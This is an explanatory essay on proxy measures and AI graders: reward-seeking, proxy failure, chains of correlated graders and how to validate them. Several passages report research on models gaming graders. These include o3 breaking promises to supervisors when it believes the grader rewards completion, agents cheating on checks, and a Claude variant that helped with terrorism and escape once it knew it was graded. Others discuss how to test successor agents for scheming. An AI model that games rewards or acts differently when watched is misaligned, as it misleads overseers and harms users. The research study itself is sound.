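Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two motives. They train two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set describes a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and a company leadership that values honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. They then give both copies the same task and compare their behaviour. A large difference in favour of whatever the grader supposedly rewards indicates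 reward-seeking.

They applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. In one test, the model could complete a programming task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. Early in training, it broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%, so by then the model's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded.

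The researchers saw a similar trend in 14 programming tests, where the documents described harmless preferences such as which kind of quotation mark to use. As training went on, the model sided more often with the grader against users or developers, though the trend was stronger in some tests than others. The model's choices changed relatively little when the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader. The trend is therefore less likely to have arisen just because later versions absorbed the documents better.

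Deliberately rewarding a model for cheating had a larger effect. Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. On average, the original shifted 33 percentage points towards the grader's supposed preference, while the trained version shifted 86 points.

The o3 versions lacked safety training, so these figures do not describe the product that OpenAI released. The effect may also be absent from other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and did not find the effect. o3 and Olmo 3 differ in too many ways for this one comparison to show why the results differ.

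A model may also behave differently when a grader is visible. The essay *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the most faulty graded tasks they could find. The model cheated on other graded tasks, but it still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the internet. It stopped refusing when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. An evaluation that resembles training may therefore make such a model's treatment of ordinary users look better or worse than it is.

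### Why training spreads behaviour that nobody rewarded

Training can spread a trait that the reward ignores if the trait is correlated with what the reward measures, as happens in animal breeding. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a very small artificial model. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, but the researchers gave some actions a trait that was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. Training could not produce the trait if no action already had it.

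How fast a behaviour spreads depends on how common it already is. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a rule inspired by population genetics:

push towards a behaviour per training step ∝ share of outputs that show it × their average advantage in reward

Training thus reinforces a trick for pleasing the grader ten times as strongly if it appears in 10% of outputs as it would a trick that appears in 1%, if both bring the same advantage. A rare trick may spread slowly for a long time and then quickly. The report found that this rule predicted behaviour after training more accurately than a trick's initial frequency alone did. Before training begins, a developer could therefore look for tricks that the proxy rewards, provided they already appear in some outputs.

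Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied training tasks make reward-seeking more likely. If a model practises on 1,000 tasks split evenly among ten kinds, it has 100 chances to learn each kind, but with 500 kinds it has only two. Learning what the grader rewards may help on all 1,000 tasks in both cases.

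The hypothesis is based on a toy mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even from a very low starting probability if training is varied enough. The same argument applies to careful reading and sound reasoning, which also help with many kinds of task, so varied training should strengthen them too. Which strategy benefits most depends on how common each is at the start and how often the grader rewards something other than good work. Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by training copies of one model for the same time, some on more varied tasks than others, and then applying Højmark and colleagues' method to each.

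### When optimisation improved the primary measure

Optimising against a proxy often works, and the simplest example is the rising part of the overoptimisation curve. In best-of-n, the first few drafts bring a large share of the possible gain with little risk, if the grader can rank replies to the same prompt.

Systems with more room to improve also tend to benefit more. Kim repeated the table experiment with five other models on 100 tables. For the model that made the most mistakes at first, revision raised the average match by about 0.09, and choosing by the grader's scores beat random choice however Kim broke ties. For a model that was already good, revision lowered the match by about 0.06. Large mistakes are easier to notice than small ones, and a poor first version has less to lose from rewriting. Kim tested only six models in all, so this tendency needs further testing.

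A proxy is safer to optimise against when it has better information. Kim limits his conclusions to graders that have no correct answer to consult. He points to earlier successes in mathematics, where developers trained models to recognise correct solutions and used them to choose among many attempts. In the dispute over training on human approval, accuracy rose substantially only after the critics fixed a set-up that had hidden most of the story from the model, though they also switched to a newer model.

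Developers can also reward the qualities that an ordinary proxy omits. OpenAI added a small amount of training on realistic conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the resulting model did better on 44 of 53 separate benchmarks covering deception, sycophancy, cheating on tests and other behaviour. Training on health conversations alone improved results in other areas, and training without any health or science data improved results on health. The model was also more resistant to prompts designed to make it misbehave.

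This is better evidence than a rise in the training reward, because the 53 benchmarks were not used in training. But they are still proxies, and a model that had learned to recognise tests of good character might also do well on them. OpenAI's result would be more convincing if combined with a test for reward-seeking.

The newest models also cheat less than older concerns might suggest. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which gave AI agents 25 scenarios in which they could pass a check dishonestly. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 did so 4.1% of the time, while models from several other developers had rates above 10%. Agents meet such opportunities many times a day in ordinary work, and even a 0.8% rate would mean about eight cases of cheating per 1,000 opportunities.

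## Why do proxies come in layers, and how do layers of heuristics fail?

Several of the optimisation experiments checked one proxy against another because human labels would have cost too much. Donald Campbell, the psychologist who warned about school tests, thought such layers of proxies develop wherever direct tests are burdensome. In a 1974 essay on the evolution of knowledge, he argued that animals and scientists learn about the world largely through indirect tests, which slower, more direct tests have shaped.

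### How vicarious selectors develop

Campbell's account begins with trial and error, which needs a source of variation, a consistent way to select among the variants, and a way to preserve those that succeed. Biological evolution meets these conditions, but a failed trial can kill the organism. A safer test that usually gives the same result is therefore a great advantage.

One of Campbell's examples is a blind person's cane. The person can find a wall by tapping it with the cane, where they might otherwise have walked into it, so the cane's movement replaces the body's. Campbell called such a substitute a vicarious selector. Allchin (1999) points out in *Do We See Through a Social Microscope?* that the cane is indirect and fallible, but the person often moves more quickly and safely with it.

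In a late paper, which the journal Evolution and Cognition (1997) published after his death, Campbell returned to three claims that he had made in 1960:

- Every real gain in knowledge comes from trying variants without knowing which will work, and keeping those that do.
- Every shortcut is itself the product of an earlier search of this kind.
- A shortcut also works by trial and error, but its trials are cheaper. The cane user still tries several directions and rejects the blocked ones.

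One selector can also act on another. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Evolutionary Epistemology* calls this a nested hierarchy. Natural selection favoured animals that felt pleasure and pain in roughly the right situations. Those feelings then select an animal's habits during its lifetime, so a mistake may lead to a burn instead of death. People can also reject a plan by thinking it through, or by listening to somebody who has tried it. Trials become less harmful at each step, but the verdict depends on more intermediate tests, any of which may be wrong.

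### What keeps a selector accurate

Campbell thought people had good reason to trust their eyes about ordinary objects, because natural selection would have removed eyes that regularly misled their owners. He saw no similar reason to trust fellow scientists. Evolution did not make people honest about their findings, so any trust between scientists depends on fragile social arrangements.

Survival alone also doesn't show that a belief is accurate. Campbell noted that the churches his relatives attended in Appalachia also produced variants, some of which spread while others died out. Languages evolve too, but Portuguese is not adapted to Portugal, and Romanian would work just as well there with a few extra words. Similarly, a measure's long use is weak evidence for it unless we know that someone would have abandoned it after bad results.

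Even a selector shaped by the right test reflects other influences. Campbell compared knowledge to a mosaic of a street, which depends on the street but also on the size of the stones and the colours available. Smaller stones reduce the distortion but don't remove it. Similarly, a pattern on a radar screen is poor evidence of an aeroplane if the radar itself could have produced it.

In the same issue of Evolution and Cognition, the philosophers Christensen and Hooker argued that Campbell's account leaves out the most important relation, the one that makes one thing a stand-in for another. Correlation is not enough, they said, because every adaptation correlates with something in the environment. They proposed that an internal state stands in for a condition if it regulates the organism's behaviour in a way that suits that condition. For example, a mosquito finds its victim by flying towards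 higher concentrations of carbon dioxide. It needs only a signal that steers it correctly at each point, not a picture of the victim or even of the whole plume of gas.

Their later paper, *The Organization of Knowledge* (1999), calls selection theory "opaque to organization". The theory describes which variants persist, but not how a system uses them. Christensen and Hooker also thought Campbell was wrong to treat the physical carrier of knowledge only as a source of distortion. In the primate eye, about 100 million light receptors feed about one million nerve fibres. This bottleneck limits what reaches the brain, but the connections that combine the signals also help make pattern recognition possible.

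This criticism does not undermine Campbell's explanation of why easier tests replace more demanding ones, but it does mean that nobody can judge a proxy by its history without knowing which decisions it guides. Campbell's colleague Linnda Caporael gives an example in the same issue. Traditional Micronesian navigators treated the canoe as still while islands moved past it and the stars revolved overhead. This is poor astronomy, but it let them find islands after several days out of sight of land. Failed voyages had tested how well the method served that purpose.

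### Predicting where a heuristic will fail

A heuristic is a procedure for solving a problem that takes little effort but doesn't guarantee the right answer. The philosopher William Wimsatt argues in *Evolution and the Metabolism of Error* that heuristics share several properties with biological adaptations. The most useful is that their errors are systematic. A heuristic fails in certain kinds of case and often errs in a particular direction, so someone who understands how it works can predict where it will fail.

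The caterpillar of the goldtail moth, for instance, climbs towards light. In spring this usually takes it to the top of a plant, where the new leaves are. If an experimenter puts the caterpillar in a T-shaped maze with a light at one end and leaves at the other, it will crawl towards the light and away from its food. Random tests on ordinary plants might never reveal this weakness. To find it, the experimenter has to know which cue the caterpillar follows and then separate that cue from the food.

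The same reasoning can work backwards from results. Wimsatt says that a heuristic may leave "footprints", characteristic errors that reveal its use. Because microscope users understand the optics, they know that certain lenses produce false colours and can recognise and correct the fault, sometimes by redesigning the instrument. Errors in a judgement are much harder to map when people don't know how they reached it.

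A heuristic also replaces the original problem with an easier one, and people may forget they have done so. Early geneticists made rapid progress by studying how traits pass from parents to offspring while ignoring how genes produce those traits. For a time, some mistook this partial solution for a complete theory of heredity. Organisms make a similar substitution when they use changes in day length to anticipate cold. Day length reliably indicates the season, but it is the same in a mild autumn as in a harsh one.

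Using a heuristic for a new purpose brings further risks, since improving a tool for one job often makes it worse for another. Old heuristics can also be hard to replace. Wimsatt calls this generative entrenchment, meaning that changing a component does more damage the more that later developments depend on it. His main example is the genetic code, which could hardly change now without disrupting almost everything built on it. A flawed measurement may survive for the same reason if enough later measurements depend on it.

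### When one link in a chain fails

Allchin applies Campbell's idea to science as a whole. A biologist cannot see a bacterium directly, so a microscope image stands in for the specimen. Notes or photographs then stand in for the image, and a published report stands in for the whole investigation. Readers cannot repeat every experiment, so they use the author's credibility to decide which reports to believe. If they don't know the author, they may rely on the reputation of the laboratory where the author trained or the institution where the author works.

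Each of these substitutes saves work. A scientist's record of accurate reports is reasonable evidence, though not a guarantee, that the next report will be accurate. But people also judge credibility by weaker signs, such as a confident voice. In seventeenth-century England, gentlemen gave weight to manners, Christian faith and virtue. Somebody has to test whether any of these signs indicates accurate reporting, and a person can acquire some of them without becoming more accurate.

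A single faulty link can spoil everything after it, and even a chain of fairly good links may be unreliable. For example, electron microscopists once saw a structure in bacteria, which they called the mesosome, that turned out to be a product of how they prepared their samples. An honest scientist with an excellent record could have described the images accurately and still misled readers. Checking the scientist's credibility more carefully would not have exposed the error, because it arose earlier, when the samples were prepared.

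One of Allchin's two remedies is to use independent lines of evidence. Wimsatt calls a result robust if several methods that could fail in different ways all support it. As with a panel of raters, agreement means little if the methods share an error. Ten laboratories that prepare bacteria in the same way may agree on a structure that doesn't exist. A microscope that works on different physical principles could check their result.

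Independent methods can be useful even when each is known to be wrong. The ecologist Richard Levins worked with models that all simplified nature heavily. He trusted a result more if it followed from several models with different assumptions, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". It is hard to establish that the errors are independent, since methods with different names may share an assumption.

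Allchin's other remedy, which he takes from the philosopher Ian Hacking, is to intervene. An observer can't tell just by looking at an image whether the specimen or the instrument caused a feature, but can make a known change to the specimen and see whether the image changes as it should. This tests only the changes that somebody thought to make. The caterpillar's maze works in the same way, because the experimenter knows where the light and the leaves are. Allchin suspects that scientists often test new colleagues like this too, by first discussing a familiar topic and comparing the answers with what they already know.

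If doubt remains, scientists can test a result directly by repeating the experiment, as some did after reports of cold fusion, but they cannot do this for everything. Wimsatt recalls Campbell's estimate that science works with about 95% trust and 5% doubt, with scientists changing which parts they doubt. Credibility may be the immediate reason a scientist accepts a report, but direct checks ultimately justify relying on it.

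### When using a proxy changes what it measures

The caterpillar's rule fails in the maze, but following it does not change where the leaves are. Other proxies become worse because they are used. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, call this proxy failure and argue that it occurs in economies, brains, animal populations and AI systems.

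Their opening case is from Hanoi in 1902, when French officials who feared plague began paying for dead rats. The piles of bodies became a nuisance, so the officials switched to paying for tails and opened the scheme to the public at one cent per tail. Rats without tails soon appeared, perhaps because people had left them alive to breed, and some residents began to farm rats. When the scheme ended, the farmers released their now worthless rats, and the rat population surged.

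In John and colleagues' terms, a regulator (here, the colonial government) has a goal (fewer rats) and rewards or selects agents (the residents) according to a proxy (the tails). The regulator usually cannot avoid using a proxy. The officials could not count every rat in the city, foresee every response to the reward, or compare residents' efforts without a common measure.

The article gives two conditions for a pressure towards proxy failure:

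- **Feedback.** The proxy has consequences for the agents, through rewards, punishments or selection.
- **Complexity.** There are ways to raise the proxy that don't advance the goal equally, or ways to advance the goal that don't raise the proxy.

Agents tend to find the easiest way to raise the proxy, which may not be the way the regulator intended. The proxy often fails only partially. A proxy with a direct causal link to the goal may be impossible to fake, and one that everybody inflates may still rank people correctly. A regulator that suffers from its own mistakes also has a reason to correct them.

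Optimising a proxy can separate it from the goal without anyone deliberately gaming it. John and colleagues describe dopamine as one of the brain's proxies for value. Addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, so the brain strengthens the habits that led to the drug, even as the person's health declines. John and colleagues also cite AI research to make the same point.

One objection, from a commentary published with the article, is that ordinary heuristics do not normally fail in this way. People often judge how common something is by how easily they can remember examples. Heavy media coverage can mislead them, but using the heuristic does not make memory a worse guide. According to the commentary, this is because memory has no goals that conflict with the person's. Similarly, a hospital may have doctors choose treatment for heart attack patients by asking at most three yes-or-no questions.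 The doctors have little reason to distort the answers, because they and the hospital both want to treat those who will benefit most. The people of Hanoi, by contrast, wanted an income more than they wanted fewer rats. In such cases, according to the commentary, bringing the two sides' goals closer together may be a better remedy than a new proxy.

The commentary is right that many heuristics have fixed weaknesses, which people can map once and then allow for. But a proxy can fail even when no goals conflict. The neural connections that a drug strengthens have no goals, and the proxy still fails because the brain uses it to select which connections to strengthen. Selection theory also shows that choosing the highest scorers favours candidates whose scores are too high by mistake, even when none of them is trying to be chosen. Conflicting goals make failure more likely, but the more general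 warning sign is that a proxy's scores affect which behaviour becomes more common.

The commentary also suggests that people would have stopped using a heuristic that got worse with use. This is Campbell's argument about selection, and it has the same weakness: a poor proxy can survive if anyone who abandons it alone ends up worse off. When Princeton University tried to stop grade inflation, no other university followed. Students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually gave up the policy.

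Another commentary, by Higgins, Gillett and Ross (2024), describes a trade-off in psychological measurement, where making a proxy easier to read can make it less faithful to what it represents. Clear criteria can also help people game a proxy. For example, students given exact marking rules can more easily see which skills they don't need to learn.

### How failure spreads through nested systems

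An agent at one level is often a regulator at the next, so a proxy's failure can affect the levels above and below it. John and colleagues illustrate this with a company that wants profit. Its managers judge the sales department by revenue, and the department judges its staff by how many phone calls they make. Staff can make more calls by cutting each one short, which loses sales. Revenue then falls, so the head of sales has a reason to change the measure. If the department hides the problem with accounting tricks, the company's profits still suffer, and its managers must act or risk bankruptcy.

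John and colleagues call this a proxy cascade, in which the highest-level test limits failure at every level below. It closely resembles Campbell's hierarchy, where slow and direct tests shape quick and indirect ones. But this protection depends on how good the highest test is. Bankruptcy may come long after the damage, and a profitable company may never go bankrupt. John and colleagues list profit as a proxy for prosperity and well-being. Competition can therefore keep a sales department working for profit without making profit a good guide to well-being.

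A regulator that responds to failure may also start an arms race, which the article calls a proxy treadmill. Mothers' bodies once used a hormone in early pregnancy as a sign that the embryo was viable. Embryos then evolved a substance that imitates the hormone. Mothers' bodies came to require more of the signal, and embryos produced more of it, in forms that last longer in the blood. Similarly, as grades rise and become less informative, universities add new admissions criteria, which applicants then learn to meet.

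Sometimes a failure at one level is useful at another. Sweetness is a proxy for the energy in food, and it fails for aspartame, which tastes about 200 times as sweet as sugar. People who want the taste without the calories benefit from that failure. Companies can also profit from products that exploit the same system in ways that harm the customer.

Whether a proxy has failed depends on whose goal it was meant to serve. Some biologists objected that a peahen does not fail when she picks a mate for his impressive tail, because her sons will inherit it and attract mates themselves. John and colleagues accept this but point out that the same preference may leave the whole population less able to survive. Braganza, John and colleagues (2024) say in their reply to the commentaries, *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, that the range of examples confirms a single underlying phenomenon. John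 and colleagues are more cautious in the original article, where they admit that it is unclear what a formal model of the shared mechanism would look like. Without such a model, we can use the theory to identify where pressure on a proxy will arise, but not how quickly the proxy will fail or how large the error will become.

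## What happens to error when one proxy stands in for another?

Because expert labels are expensive, a team may use them only at the start of a chain of proxies. Experts judge a few hundred replies, and the team finds that crowd workers mostly agree with them. It then buys thousands of crowd ratings to check a large grader. Running that grader on every reply also costs too much, so the team adopts a smaller, cheaper one that agrees with it. Every link has passed a check, but nobody has compared the small grader with the experts. As in the chain of scientific trust that Allchin described, a fault at one link can make every later link unreliable.

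### Chains of correlations

Two measures that both correlate with a third need not correlate with each other. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *when is correlation transitive*, proves how far apart they can be. Take the marks of the experts, the large grader and the small grader, and let a and b be the correlations at the two links. We can split the experts' marks into a part that the large grader's marks predict and a remainder, and split the small grader's marks in the same way. Then:

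end-to-end correlation = ab + q × √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

where q is the correlation between the two remainders. Neither check reveals q, which can be anything from −1 to 1. If a and b are both 0.8, ab is 0.64 and the second term ranges from −0.36 to +0.36. The small grader's correlation with the experts could therefore be anywhere from 0.28 to 1.

The value of q depends on how the errors are related. Suppose the large grader scores warm replies too high, so the experts score them lower than its scores would predict. If the small grader scores them lower than the large grader does, it departs from the large grader in the same direction as the experts, so q is positive and some of the error cancels. If the small grader scores them even higher, q is negative and the errors add up. If its departures are unrelated to the experts', q is 0 and the correlations multiply, giving 0.64 for two links of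 0.8 and 0.51 for three.

The small grader may also reproduce the large one's overly generous scoring exactly, for instance because its developers trained it on the large one's verdicts. A comparison of the two graders then counts this shared error as agreement, which makes the link between them look strong.

*Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (Cook, 2019) treats a correlation as the cosine of an angle, which helps with longer chains. The angle between the two ends of a chain is at most the sum of the angles along it. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to about 37°, so three such links can add up to about 111°, which has a cosine of about −0.35. In that case the small grader would tend to prefer the replies that the experts like less, even though every link in the chain has a correlation of 0.8.

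| Correlation at every link | Two links, unrelated errors | Two links, worst case | Three links, unrelated errors | Three links, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.51 | −0.35 |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.34 | −0.73 |

A chain of two equally strong correlations guarantees a positive correlation between the first and last measures only if each exceeds 0.71. In a chain of three, each must exceed 0.87. The worst case is unlikely in practice. According to the LessWrong essay, someone who knows only the two correlations, a and b, should expect the third to equal their product, ab, on average, but knowing what causes the correlations should change that estimate.

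### Chains of yes-or-no labels

Suppose crowd workers match the experts' pass-or-fail verdicts on 90% of replies, and a grader matches the crowd workers on 85%. In the worst case, the two sets of disagreements fall on different replies, and the grader matches the experts on only 75%. In the best case, the grader disagrees with the crowd workers on every reply they got wrong. Because there are only two possible verdicts, it agrees with the experts on all of those replies, and it matches them on 95% overall. If the disagreements are independent, the grader matches the experts on 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15, or 78%, of replies.

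A guarantee of 75% is weak, since a grader that passed everything in the running example would already match the panel on 65%.

The same arithmetic shows how a check against a proxy can count an improvement as an error. The team's grader disagrees with the panel on 825 of 10,000 replies. Suppose a smaller grader disagrees with the team's grader on 500 replies. If the team's grader was right about all 500, the smaller one matches the panel on only 86.75% of replies. If all 500 are among the 825 mistakes, the smaller grader matches the panel on 96.75% and is the better of the two. The two graders agree on 95% of replies in both cases.

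### Averaging several graders

Teams also run several graders side by side and average their marks, or take a majority vote. If the graders are equally accurate, the error variance of their average is:

error variance of the average = error variance of one grader × (c + (1 − c)/k)

where k is the number of graders and c is the correlation between their errors. As with human raters, shared errors set a floor, and here the variance can never fall below c times that of a single grader.

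Suppose each grader's marks are typically off by one point on the ten-point scale, each costs 2 cents a reply, and c is 0.39. For 10,000 replies, the team would get:

| Graders | Cost | Typical error if independent | Typical error if c = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | $600 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 5 | $1,000 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 9 | $1,800 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Unlimited | – | 0 | 0.62 |

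With c = 0.39, nine graders are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (1 / (0.39 + 0.61/9)), and adding more graders could never raise this above about 2.6 (1/0.39). Even that limit may be too high, because c does not measure constant error that all the graders share.

The value of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of 100 people. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, while models with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

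The best single model scored 71.8%, almost the same as the whole panel, and beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two similar datasets. Kohli chose the best model after seeing the results, which favours it a little, but hardly enough to explain a gap of 6.5 points. More complex ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. The models were from 2024 and 2025.

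Newer models are more accurate, but their errors can overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had graders choose the better of two replies from the benchmark RewardBench 2. Ten graders, built from five small open models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent graders. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent graders. Leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as different Google models did.

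The experiment does not show why the graders share errors. Some of these errors may be mistakes in the benchmark's labels, since three good graders would all disagree with a wrong label.

The small open models made more errors than the leading ones, but shared few errors with them. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective size, from 1.9 independent graders to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%.

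Shared errors can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. When ten graders vote on 100 pairs, an analyst might treat the votes as 1,000 independent observations. In one set of resampled tests, Hossain and colleagues found a statistically significant difference 79% of the time when they counted every vote this way, but only 52% of the time when they counted each pair once. Counting each pair once is safer and requires no estimate of the error correlation.

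### Agreement among graders and agreement with people

A panel of graders can agree about something other than what people value. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested this with 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and daily life in eight Indian languages. Five models and three people marked every answer. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of markers:

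| What they marked | Two graders | Two people | A grader and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

Noise in the marks does not explain the low figures in the last column. If graders and people were equally noisy measures of the same thing, a grader and a person would correlate at about 0.36 in the first two rows. Spearman's correction for noise gives an estimate of how closely the graders' common opinion matches the people's common opinion:

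0.21 / √(0.36 × 0.36) ≈ 0.58

The same calculation gives 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for task quality, which had the most checkable criteria. Averaging more graders gives a better estimate of the graders' common opinion, which helps only as far as that opinion matches people's.

Mukherjee and colleagues also compared averages of graders with a single person, measuring both against the mean of the other two people. When the paper's angles are converted to correlations, the average of five graders reached about 0.38 on linguistic acceptability, while one person reached 0.43. On hallucinations, the figures were 0.41 and 0.44. On task quality, averaging two graders was enough to beat one person.

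The paper projects that no number of graders would match one person on the first two criteria. This is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that the benefit of each extra grader shrinks faster than the averaging formula implies. By that formula, eight or nine similar graders would match one person on hallucinations, and an unlimited number would roughly match one person on linguistic acceptability. Either way, Mukherjee and colleagues found that agreement among graders is poor evidence of agreement with people. The gap varied by language, from large in Bengali to almost nothing in Telugu, and some of the models were old.

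### When models check the test for other models

Graders can share errors with the systems they grade as well as with each other. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, studied tests made of paired sentences, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes an item if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Some items have bad labels because native speakers do not prefer the sentence the designers intended to be acceptable. Designers usually pay people to find such items, and a language model would be cheaper.

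A model can agree with people on most items and still be a poor replacement for them at catching bad labels. When Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna chose the better sentence in 348 English pairs, they matched the majority of people on 94–95%, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9–20% of the bad labels, while a single person caught 47%. Raw agreement could hide this weakness because only 19 of the English items had bad labels. That small number also makes the detection rates imprecise.

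The larger problem was that Gemini was more likely to reject good items that other models got wrong. Tang and Qu used Gemini's ratings of single sentences as their main filter because these had detected bad labels best overall. They then tested ten small open models on the English pairs and 1,693 pairs in Quebec French. Among items whose labels people supported, the open models' accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on those Gemini flagged as faulty than on those it accepted. Removing all the flagged items raised the open models' scores by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random did not change them.

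The items a person objected to also tended to be hard for models, but the gap was smaller, at 13.7 points. In French, Gemini's filter removed 426 items, only 85 of which had bad labels, and left 27 bad labels in place. Tang and Qu then set their method in advance and repeated the test in Dutch, where the gap was 13.4 points.

The filter hardly changed the ranking of the ten models, so it would have done little harm to a team that only wanted to know which model was best. But it would have removed many of the failures that a team would need to measure how often models fail where people succeed.

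### Models as the reference standard

Some chains of proxies include no human evaluator. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments on overoptimisation used a reward model as the reference, and Landesberg and Narayan used GPT-5. A model can label far more outputs than people can, which makes it useful for studying how a statistical method behaves. But a correction fitted to a model's labels removes only the difference between the proxy and that model.

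In the running example, suppose a small grader agrees with the large grader on 95% of the replies the large grader passes and 95% of those it fails. The small grader's pass rate is then 59.2%. If the team treats the large grader's verdicts as the truth and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction, it gets 60.25%, which is the large grader's own pass rate and still well short of the panel's 65%.

The risk is greater when models supply both the evidence and the standard for judging it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a proposal to have AI agents research the safety of their successors. Each generation would help establish that the next is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. Researchers cannot safely test for scheming by letting a powerful system act freely and watching what it does, so they would have to combine many indirect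 tests.

The paper describes ten hypothetical studies that each suggest the next agent is safe. If the studies are independent, together they make scheming very unlikely, but they may all rest on one theory of how agents behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of scheming was 20% beforehand and each study halves the odds. Ten independent studies would reduce the chance to about 1 in 4,000. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the studies would have looked just as reassuring for a scheming agent. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 40, and further studies based on the same theory would hardly lower it.

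Bowkis and colleagues trace such dependence to agents with the same training, human reviewers with the same biases, and studies with the same methods. They expect it to be worse for AI-written research than for human research, because copies of one model have far more in common than human colleagues do. They also warn that a group of studies can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated. In a related result, Hossain and colleagues found that when graders' errors were concentrated in a small group, the average correlation could fall while the majority's verdicts became less reliable.

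The argument about research is conceptual, and the grader experiments test a much simpler task, but they support the argument's premise that models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues consider relying on a few key studies as one remedy, but somebody must choose those studies, and if an agent chose them, its choice would need checking too.

### Checking the last proxy directly

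A team can avoid most of this uncertainty by comparing the last proxy in the chain with the primary measure. It draws a random sample of the replies that the small grader will judge in practice, and has the panel label them. Suppose the sample shows a correlation of 0.51 between the small grader and the panel, which is what three links of 0.8 would give if their errors were unrelated. At $8 a label, the team would learn:

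| Evidence | Cost of panel labels | Plausible range for the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Three links of 0.8, no direct check | – | −0.35 to 1 |
| 25 replies | $200 | 0.14 to 0.75 |
| 100 replies | $800 | 0.35 to 0.64 |
| 300 replies | $2,400 | 0.42 to 0.59 |

The first row shows the mathematically possible range, and the others show approximate 95% confidence intervals. Even with only 25 labels, a negative correlation would be very unlikely.

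Longer chains do not need more panel labels, because the team can run every grader on the same replies. The team can then see at which link agreement drops and whether the graders make the same mistakes. Running the large grader on 300 replies costs $6.

A direct check may also show that the last link costs more than it saves. In the running example, if the small grader's departures from the large one are random, its correlation with the panel is about 0.74, compared with 0.83 for the large grader. With 300 panel labels and 10,000 further replies, the large grader gave the precision of about 900 panel labels. To match that with the small grader, the team would need roughly 125 more panel labels, which would cost $1,000, whereas running the large grader on all those replies costs about $200.

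## How can a proxy be kept valid while it is in use?

Even a direct comparison with the primary measure shows only how good a proxy was when it was checked. Afterwards, the system changes, users bring new requests and developers keep whatever scores well on the proxy, so its agreement with the primary measure can fall even if the proxy itself stays the same. Several safeguards can slow or reveal this decline, but each has drawbacks and misses some kinds of failure.

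### One measure to optimise and another to check

The simplest safeguard is to choose outputs with one measure and judge them with another. Garrabrant recommends this against regressional error, which arises because the highest scores are partly due to luck. In the earlier example, the grader gave its 100 top-rated replies an average of 8.67. An unbiased second grader with unrelated errors would give them about 8.13, as the panel did. But if both graders overrate warm replies, the second will repeat the mistake.

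In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used separate measures to develop, choose and test training methods. AI agents developed methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including sycophancy, in small models, trying to raise scores on three to five benchmarks for each kind. The researchers then used another benchmark, which the agents never saw, to choose among the leading methods. Finally, they tested the chosen method in simulated conversations that had played no part in any choice. The model trained with this method did better than the untrained model on almost every kind of misbehaviour.

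The third set was useful in an extra run on sycophancy, where the agents could only try methods that a grader considered novel. The best of these methods scored higher than the best ordinary method on the benchmarks but did worse in the simulated conversations, where it barely improved on the untrained model. A language model graded those conversations, so this last check was also a proxy.

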